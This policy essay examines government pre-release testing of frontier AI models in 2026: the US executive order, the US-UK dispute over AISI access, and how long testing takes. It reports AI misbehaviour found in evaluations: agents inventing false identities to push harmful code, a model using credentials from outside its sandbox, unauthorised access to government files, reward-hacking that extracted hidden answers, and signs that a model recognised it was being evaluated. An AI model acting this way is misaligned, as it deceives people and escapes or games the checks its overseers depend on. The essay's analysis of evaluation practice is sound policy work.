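In May, reporters heard a great deal about how long testing would take and whether it would be mandatory, but they did not attribute concerns about secrets, leaks or lawsuits to any particular company. Those concerns appear mainly in lawyers' advice. Ropes & Gray told clients that access before release raises "significant intellectual property and competitive concerns" and that developers should study the confidentiality terms before opting in.

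A tester who has a model weeks before launch knows what it can do and roughly when it will appear. With the safeguards off, the tester may also learn how the developer gets particular results, and all of this would be useful to rivals. Some government employees leave to work for AI companies, and the May 2026 agreements let evaluators from several agencies take part. A nondisclosure term allows punishment after a leak, but the rival would still have the information.

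Theft of the model itself would be worse. If a government holds its own copy of the weights, attackers have a second place to steal them from, and the developer does not control the defences there. A company can avoid this by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers reach it over a secure connection. That protects the weights, but what the testers see could still leak. It may also be hard to combine with classified testing, because the government's questions to the model are then secret too.

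The legal worry is that a tester's findings could be used against the company in court. If a government report described a model's ability to break into hospital systems, and the company released the model anyway, a hospital attacked with it would want the report as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Ropes & Gray sees a related risk in the order's cybersecurity clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws, because a court could later require participants to hand over what they had shared. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect some of that material, but companies would need to check that it covers what they share.

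Declining to take part also has legal risks. The same firm expects voluntary frameworks with wide participation to become standards of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. A developer that refused testing when all its competitors accepted it might then look negligent.

The worry that test findings could later be used against a company is one of the weaker reasons for refusing testing. Developers already test for dangerous capabilities and publish many of the results, so they create most of the potentially damaging records themselves. OpenAI put AISI's unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra into its own system card. For the public, a record that makes it harder for a company to ignore a known danger is an advantage of testing. The worry is more reasonable when a finding is preliminary or mistaken, because a company might have to defend itself years later against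 a test that nobody would trust by then.

### Requests from many governments

A company that agrees to testing by the US and UK governments may find it awkward to refuse other governments. Each can have its own tests, security rules and timetable, and each needs help from engineers who know the model. The requests can also conflict. A tech industry source told Axios in May that companies did not know whether giving a model to the US government for up to 90 days would stop them from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The signed order does not resolve this.

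The NSA's role is a further difficulty for developers outside the United States. Ropes & Gray warns that their home governments may object if they submit models to an American intelligence agency. The firm also notes that the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, so a multinational company has to plan for both systems.

Governments could reduce the repetition by sharing results or testing jointly, as the American and British institutes have sometimes done. Results that depend on the NSA's classified measurements will be harder to share, and a company cannot count on one country accepting another's test. Still, because the objection is to uncoordinated testing, it gives a company no reason to refuse the first government that asks.

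### From voluntary review to licensing

Sacks warned Trump that voluntary vetting could in practice become a licensing regime, with companies needing the government's permission to release a model, according to Politico reporting relayed by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. He also told Trump that a later administration might easily make the vetting compulsory. In public, he accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build permanent machinery in Washington.

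He had some grounds for this. A week before the planned signing, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had compared the coming system to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and Wiles had publicly rebuked him. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking the president to make testing and approval a condition of release. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a poll in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. Axios reported that some of those involved in the drafting had pushed for a mandatory framework.

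The White House officials who drafted the order pointed to its ban on licensing. They also argued that the order would not bind a future administration. The second point is true, but it does not answer Sacks's concern that a future president would find a threshold, a trained staff and a cooperative industry already in place, and would need only to change "may" to "must". Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report, says that binding regulation would have to come from Congress, which is a larger obstacle than Sacks allowed for.

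Frazier and Rozenshtein make the better case against him. They argue that without an order, the government still gets access to models, but through private conversations and on terms that vary from case to case. In their view, if an AI-enabled attack then does serious damage, a White House under pressure will improvise something harsher than the voluntary scheme it turned down. They accept that a voluntary programme can become a template for a compulsory one, but consider the risk worth taking.

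The events of June at least partly support their view. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic showed that the administration could get a model withdrawn without a licensing system, and staying out of voluntary testing would not have protected a company from such an order. Sacks could fairly answer that the directive shows how readily officials will use whatever power they have, and that a regular review gives them more of it.

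### Access as a weapon

Officials might also use testing to harm a company they dislike. They could find that its models exceed the secret threshold, take the full 30 days each time, object to its choice of partners, and treat its competitors more leniently. Because the criteria are classified, outsiders could not easily tell whether the treatment was fair.

Anthropic was the obvious potential target. The Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models, and the two were in court. Under the order, the NSA director sets the threshold on behalf of the Secretary of War, who runs the Pentagon. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who called this much discretion a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize"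 the policy against companies like Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said he would watch for attempts to use testing to press companies into changing their products for partisan reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, gave a similar warning.

Kahn describes something similar from before the order was issued. According to press reports, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. It had not applied the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. Officials may have had a reason unrelated to the dispute, since Mythos was the first model of its kind and had alarmed the banks. But a company in Anthropic's position would reasonably notice the difference. In mid-June, after the Commerce directive, Adam Thierer said in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight.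 That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

All these warnings came from think tanks, campaigners and a senator. Anthropic itself welcomed the order and said it looked forward to helping carry it out. It may not have shared the fear, or may have thought that voicing it would make matters worse. The best remedy would be a published threshold, applied by officials who have no quarrel with any of the companies. The order provides neither, so I take this objection more seriously than the one about lawsuits.

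### How the companies differ

One person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the May draft, and Politico reported that the company backed the general outline. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Kahn reports that Anthropic had also indicated its support, despite its fight with the Pentagon.

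After the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft praised the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "gets the balance right" (quoted in LaCasse, *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*).

Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the order, but their companies had different records on testing. Musk's xAI had signed an agreement with CAISI two weeks before the cancelled ceremony, and Meta had not signed one. So even if both men lobbied against the order, that would not show that both companies objected to being tested. A company could also support the order without being happy with 90 days. CNN's industry sources said that many AI companies preferred a shorter review, and OpenAI could have backed the outline while asking for fewer days.

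Commercial interest may explain part of the split. OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving CAISI their models, so a national framework would require little more of them and might hold their rivals to the same standard. Neither company has said this, and it is an inference from their position. Small developers have more reason to worry about the cost. The White House previewed its unpublished framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. More than 25 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked for the framework to be published and argued that secrecy would entrench the largest companies.

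Supporters of the order also had complaints before the end of June. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described a memo in which Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry had begun to wish for the kind of regulation Biden had favoured. They had counted on the administration to leave them alone, and now preferred formal rules to unpredictable requests.

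## The White House's case for testing American models first

American officials think their government should be the first to test models built in the United States. In their view, a model that can attack computer systems should go first to the developer's home government, so that it can secure its own systems before anyone else, including allies, gets access. The position became public in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. Less than three weeks later, the White House had reportedly changed its mind.

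### The argument for going first

The clearest public statement of the position comes from an unnamed Trump administration official, who told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models and make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been US policy with every new frontier model.

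If a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that federal agencies run, agencies that get it a few weeks before anyone else can try it on their own networks and fix what it finds. The model is then less dangerous to them once others have it. The remark about American companies is a different kind of reason, based on who has a claim on the technology. That reason would still apply if every federal network were secure. The Bletchley and Seoul texts lend it some support, since both give a developer's home government a special role in testing.

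The security concern is a good reason to delay a public release but a weaker reason to keep a model from AISI, because British testers are not going to attack American networks. Their access could still add to the danger if someone stole the model or misused an account that has the safeguards off, or if British agencies learned of flaws in American systems before the Americans did.

Tests can also go wrong. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs in AISI's cyber tests in summer 2026, and that 17 of the 19 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent made up false identities to persuade the maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. An American official could reasonably cite that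 episode, but American companies' own tests also went wrong that summer, including the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Even a sound argument for letting American testers go first would not justify excluding AISI from testing before release. As Politico described it, the request lasted until the US government had tested the models, so AISI's time with them before launch depended on how quickly the Americans worked. If American testers finished two weeks before launch, AISI would have two weeks, but if they used all the available time, AISI would get the model no earlier than the public and could not test it before release.

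The request followed a similar one in June, when the same office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source cited by Axios. Axios said it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The executive order signed that month had promised a voluntary process, but OpenAI executives said at a briefing that no such framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

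CNBC reported in August, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House calls participation voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official who insisted that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

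So the administration did have a habit of influencing who got new models early, but it is harder to believe that this had always applied to AISI. In a Lords debate on 16 June, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a minister said that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Ticong points out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5, too, to selected US organisations after a US government review, and AISI could still test it. The official may have meant only that the United States had always gone first and that Britain had followed in good time. If so, the policy was old, but Mythos 5.1 was the first model for which it disadvantaged AISI.

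### The British reply

British officials replied, and repeated throughout September, that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can deal with them alone. That month, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. The incident supports the British position. An American model can evidently reach a foreign government's systems whether or not that government has had a chance to examine it, and securing American networks first would not have protected the Australian website.

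AISI's tests also help Americans, because most users of the models it tests are not British. In a written answer of 27 March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. Narayan was describing his own government's institute, and his answer doesn't establish how serious the flaws were. But Anthropic gave a compatible account in September 2025, according to Ticong. The company said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and that it had used their findings in changing its defences.

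Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a model that only CAISI has tested has been examined less thoroughly than it could have been, and American users are among those who lose out.

An American official could accept all of this and still want to go first. The two positions conflict only when there is too little time for both governments to test a model before launch, or the Americans don't want to share that time. But a rule that favours home governments would never put Britain first, because Britain is not home to any major AI developer, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes.

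### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Parliament

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 together on 1 September. They share one underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add more partners, domestic and international, "as quickly as possible". AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but not Mythos 5.1.

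By 9 September the Financial Times had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which had not verified the story itself, the newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic did not explain why. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency also had no access to 5.1, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 that week.

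The British government did not deny the report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week". When Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them. The answer quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* did not mention the missing model.

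Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, was the first named official to confirm that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 when it was released. He did so in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had complained to him on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting. That complaint concerned an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce and did not mention Mythos. De Zoete wrote that "Anthropic made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at release, according to Kelly. His statement leaves open whether Anthropic or the White House had made that decision.

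De Zoete played down the loss. He noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and wrote that its "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported. He seems to reason that leading models advance together, so testing one shows roughly what the others can do. His point is fair, at least for capability, since GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview.

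A test of one model is a poor guide to how another behaves. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, while Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, did so in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If two models from one company can differ that much, a test of OpenAI's Astra reveals little about whether Mythos 5.1 would stay within its limits. In a separate Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but AISI had no chance to check Anthropic's measurement before the launch.

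### The request from the National Cyber Director's office

On 24 September Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and the White House did not respond to either outlet. The request is fairly well established, because officials on both sides of the Atlantic described it in the same way, but nobody had confirmed it on the record.

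The date of the White House's request is less clear. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as the example. If the request came before 1 September, it would explain why AISI did not get that model. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only two days after Mythos 5.1, and AISI had tested Astra beforehand. The Americans may have finished testing Astra sooner, or the request may have come after AISI had begun work on it. Alternatively, nobody may have asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, and the company may have been careful because the June directive had cut off its foreign users. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the White House's request led Anthropic to stop the British review, which goes further than the public evidence.

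It is also unclear which other models the request covered. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly took the report to mean that AISI would not get these either, but neither company had confirmed it. All three were already on the market when Politico's story appeared, so AISI had lost only the chance to test them before release.

The news came out in an awkward week for Burnham, who had gone to the United Nations in New York to promote AISI. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" between nations, with the goal of a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

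Some commentators had already suggested motives that had little to do with securing networks. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued after the Financial Times story that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer commenting from the American side, blamed British regulation of online speech and wrote that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". No official account of the request supports either explanation, but a White House with these motives would have had no reason to let AISI in once American systems were secure.

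### The reversal and the releases after it

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. According to LBC, the Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. Neither the White House nor the two companies confirmed the story at the time.

Narayan said on the record the next day that AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". That model is Google's, and reports of the White House's request do not mention Google, so his statement alone does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, which made it hard for Narayan to announce that access was back. He said that, after "the conversations we've had", he was very confident AISI would be able to test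 the latest models. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

In September, The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Help Net Security reported that AISI, Frontier Design and METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had all tested the underlying model before its release. Mythos 5.1 now looks more like an exception, although Opus 5.5 came out between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and AISI may not have tested that model before release either.

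OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*) and has said that AISI tested a version of it beforehand. This case is more telling because the model solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every attempt, so any rule meant to keep the most dangerous hacking models in the United States until American networks were ready should have applied to it.

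Still, neither release proves that the White House dropped its request that the companies wait for American testing. AISI could have tested both models before release even with the request in place, provided that the Americans finished early enough. The dates on which the American centre and AISI each received the models would show whether the White House withdrew the request or the two governments learned to work within it. The companies know those dates and could include them in their system cards.

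Another clash may be some way off. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the same day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Americans who worry about who gains knowledge of their models may object to this more than they did to AISI testing for Britain alone.

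### A willing company and its government

People who debate voluntary testing usually assume that the company decides whether to share its model. AISI can appeal to a company's interests by testing well, working quickly and keeping secrets, and until September 2026 that had been enough with Anthropic, which had given AISI its earlier Mythos models. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it described wider access as something to arrange with the US government. It would probably have shared Mythos 5.1 with AISI too if the choice had been entirely its own, though it has not said so publicly.

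The White House made a request and, as far as anyone has reported, gave no order. But the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could cut off a company's foreign users within hours, and Anthropic still needed Washington's cooperation to bring in international partners, so it had little to gain from testing what would happen if it refused. The official who said that decisions on releases rest entirely with the companies may have been right about the law, but Anthropic was less free to refuse in practice than that statement suggests.

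Better testing by AISI would not have solved this problem, and Narayan had to take it up with Washington. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could bind Anthropic's business in Britain but not the White House. If Britain required a company to share a model and the American government told it not to, the company would most likely keep the model out of Britain.

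LBC reported that Narayan said Britain should develop more of the technology itself to have more influence over how AI shapes the future. The government told the Lords in June that it was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, including £500 million directly in British AI firms. American developers spend far more, and the investment will not produce a British frontier model soon.

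## How long testing takes and what waiting costs

If American testers need ten days with a new model, AISI can test it afterwards without delaying the launch, but if they need sixty, either AISI loses testing time or the company launches late. Uncertainty about how long testing takes also explains why the review windows under discussion in 2026 differed. Industry officials reportedly wanted 14 days, the draft order set 90 and the signed order set 30. Known tests have lasted from a few days to six months, partly because testers were trying to answer different questions.

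### What testers do with the time

METR, a private evaluator, provides an unusually exact record of one test. It spent two weeks in November 2025 testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. Government testers have to go through much the same steps.

Testing starts with setting up access. OpenAI gave METR an early version of the model on 4 November and access to the model's written reasoning a day later. METR also sent OpenAI questions, such as whether training had given the model any reason to hide its thinking, and received the most important answers on 10 November. A company can do nearly all of this before the model is finished, and the process gets quicker with practice. By June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a written set-up guide for outside assessors and could update its answers to an earlier questionnaire.

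Testers then adapt their tasks to the model. They connect it to tools and decide how much computing each attempt may use. In the Codex-Max test, METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, its highest limit until then. METR staff also found seven faulty tasks by reading the early version's failed attempts. Some of these tasks assumed tools that the model did not have. Building new tests takes much longer (AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy range), but testers can do that after finishing one model and before starting the next.

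Running the tasks is mostly automated, so more hardware usually shortens this step. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. That is about 80 years, but ten thousand chips could finish it in three days. A single long attempt, such as GPT-6 Astra's runs of nearly two days on Zero Energy, is harder to speed up. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 kept searching for software flaws for several days. If testers discover a set-up mistake after a run like that, they have lost most of a working week.

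Expert review depends more on people. METR used a software monitor to look for runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or breaking its rules instead of solving the task. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff who read them confirmed 14. METR reports a model's result as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Marking the 14 runs as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

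METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it before publication, although both sides informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential material. The approval step can delay publication of the findings, but it need not delay the model's launch.

Repair and retesting are the hardest steps to fit around a launch, because a repair changes what testers have just examined. Some retesting is quick. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes replaying jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. Before the launch of GPT-5.5, experts got past the model's own refusals on dangerous biology, but a separate filter detected the important attempts, and OpenAI confirmed that the launch version blocked them. A company can adjust such a filter without changing the model, but if it has to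 retrain the model, testers may need to repeat much of their work.

Everything up to the draft report can therefore overlap with the company's own safety tests and launch preparations, provided that testers get something close to the final model. A serious repair can't overlap in this way, but it would be odd to attribute all of that delay to testing, because the company would have had to fix the flaw at some point unless it disagreed with the testers about whether the flaw was serious.

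### Early versions and final ones

The overlap works only if testers start on a version that the company is still changing. This caused problems later in METR's November test. OpenAI supplied a second version on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that it was final. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. Unless METR says otherwise, the results in its report date from after that warning. METR sent OpenAI the draft only two days after the warning.

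The first eight days produced few of the final measurements, but by the end of them METR had found the faulty tasks and had its software working. Without that preparation, it could hardly have repeated so much of the test so quickly.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a model changes in the last weeks before release. For GPT-5.5, both CAISI and AISI received what OpenAI called a "representative launch checkpoint", along with a version that refused fewer cyber requests. Apollo Research also tested a "representative" checkpoint and compared it with an earlier one. The company judges whether a checkpoint is representative, and testers have to trust that judgment unless they also get the final version.

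A former technical employee of OpenAI has called it bad practice to test checkpoints, while OpenAI says they are nearly identical to the models it releases, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI may well be right about most checkpoints. But AISI's results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a month apart, differed enough to change its conclusion about industrial control systems, so testers need a way to spot the exceptions.

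Testers could run a sample of the same tasks on both the early and final versions. If the scores differ by no more than chance would explain, the early results probably still hold. This check should take days instead of weeks, but it would miss a change that affected only tasks outside the sample. Testers would also learn little about filters and monitoring that the company adds at the end, so safeguards are the least suited to early testing.

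### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for the newer o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the change "reckless".

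The complaint was also about the kind of testing OpenAI did. OpenAI had said it would test for misuse by training models further on specialised data, to find out what a determined attacker could get from them. That takes custom datasets and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also cited its automated tests and said there was no agreed requirement to do the extra training.

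Automation may explain some of the change. Later testers could reuse many of the methods that GPT-4's testers had to invent. But automation saves much less time on the extra training or on expert review of the results. When American and British government testers jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they called their findings preliminary and noted that their time and resources had been limited.

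The accounts in the Financial Times were anonymous, but later records are consistent with them. Seven months after they were published, METR had two weeks to test Codex-Max, and in 2026 Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

### What more days would add

For some purposes, testers would clearly learn more from a longer test. AISI capped GPT-5.5 at 50 million tokens per attempt on small cyber tasks and 100 million on its cyber ranges, and performance was still improving at those limits. The results therefore underestimate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. They also have wide margins of error. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in five tries 90.5% of the time, plus or minus 12.9 points. GPT-5.4 did so 71.4% of the time, plus or minus 19.8 points, so the two ranges overlap. More tasks and attempts would narrow the margins.

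OpenAI's system card says GPT-5.5 finished the Last Ones range in one of ten attempts, but the figure reported later was two. AISI may have completed another run after OpenAI finalized the text. With so few attempts, one more success doubles the rate.

METR's two weeks with Codex-Max also left gaps. Its staff could not run OpenAI's own Codex software on exactly the same tasks as their standard set-up, and they examined only 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. They did not assess whether a model might sabotage work inside the company, because a convincing answer might need much closer collaboration with OpenAI. They also did not test for help with biological or chemical weapons, and they relied on several assurances from OpenAI that they had not verified.

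Extra days of testing would not have solved METR's problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

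Repeating the same tasks for another month would mostly have produced more cheating. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so its staff might have to rewrite tasks or build new ones. Running more samples also would not make a model less likely to suspect a test. In one of Apollo's tests, which rewarded GPT-5.5 for deliberately doing badly, 52% of samples contained clear signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated.

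Two weeks seems to be enough for a prepared team to repeat a standard set of tests on a nearly finished model and write up the results. That leaves little time to fix a serious flaw and test again, which 30 days would often allow. Ninety days is hard to justify for testing alone, though the draft order was also meant to give agencies time to prepare their defences. These estimates rely heavily on METR's experience with one model. Tests could take longer in classified settings, or when they cover biological risks that need laboratory work.

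### Seven weeks at the top

For a company, the cost of a delay depends partly on how soon a better model is released. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable models are. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

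Suppose a company is ready to release the best model in the world, and a rival will release a better one in 49 days. If the company waits 14 days for testing, it loses 29% of its time in the lead. If it waits 30 days, it loses 61%. A 90-day wait is 184% of the lead, so the company's model would come out 41 days after the rival's.

The last column of the table assumes that testers start when the company has 21 days of its own preparation left. The 21-day figure is invented.

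| Testing period | Share of a 49-day lead | Days in the lead if the company stops and waits | Days in the lead if 21 days overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 35 | 49 |
| 30 days | 61% | 19 | 40 |
| 90 days | 184% | None | None |

The shortened tests of 2025 also look different when compared with how long a model stays in the lead. GPT-4's six months of testing were about half as long as its time in the lead. A 30-day wait in 2026 would take up a slightly larger share of a company's lead.

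These percentages probably overstate the commercial loss. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be meaningful. In mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, although the margin of error on each score spanned more than ten points. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

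A model can also lose the lead to another from the same company. Three of the five longest leads since GPT-4's ended this way, according to Epoch's dates: OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini, its GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and its GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. OpenAI lost no customers to a rival in those cases. Customers also don't all switch on the day an index changes, and a company can keep selling its older models while it waits.

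OpenAI, for example, delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks in June 2026 at the government's request, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*. That is 29% of a typical lead, yet OpenAI was still at the top of Epoch's index through the end of June with GPT-5.5 Pro. It may have lost sales and useful feedback because of the delay.

Customers bear some of the burden too. TechTarget advises businesses to settle in their contracts who pays when a government review delays a product. It also notes that the June order doesn't specify what happens if a review finds a national security problem. A company can plan for a fixed wait of 14 or even 30 days much more easily than for one with no clear end.

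### When waiting costs less

Overlapping the government's test with the company's own release preparations reduces the delay most. In the example above, it eliminates the delay from a 14-day test and cuts the delay from a 30-day test to nine days. David Sacks's claim that companies could comply with a 30-day window without delaying releases is therefore plausible, but only if they give the government access about a month before they would otherwise be ready to release. A company that waits until its model is finished to hand it over will lose the full 30 days.

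Testing can also continue after a limited release. When OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group, it wrote that it was still testing the safeguards during the preview, after experts and outside testers had looked for gaps. This avoids some of the wait, but the first users get access before testing is complete.

Waiting also hurts a developer less when its rivals wait too. If every developer releases 30 days late, each still gets its 49 days in the lead, whereas a developer that waits alone stays 30 days behind where it would have been, though the gap does not grow with each new model. The June order would not produce an equal wait even if every developer took part, because a rival whose model is better at office work but worse at hacking could fall below the threshold and launch immediately.

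Foreign developers would not wait either, but a 30-day delay is unlikely to put them ahead. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the previous November. A 30-day delay would cut that six-month lead by about a sixth, and a 90-day delay would cut it by half.

The White House order counts its 30-day window back from the date partners get access to the model. Whether this saves a company time depends on the alternative. A 90-day window before partner access would have made the wait three times as long. But if the order had counted the 30 days back from the public launch, a company with a two-month partner stage would have lost no time, because officials could have tested the model while partners were using it. For a company with no partner stage, the two ways of counting give the same result.

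### The dates that would settle it

Governments and companies could resolve much of this argument by publishing a short timeline for each test, as METR did for Codex-Max. The timeline would show when testers received each version, finished their main runs and reported each serious finding. Publishing the date of a finding would help even if the finding itself were too sensitive to describe.

After about twenty tests, anyone could see when testers tend to make serious findings. If nearly all come in the first ten days, the companies that wanted a 14-day window were right. If many come in the third or fourth week, or only after testers get the final version, 14 days is too short.

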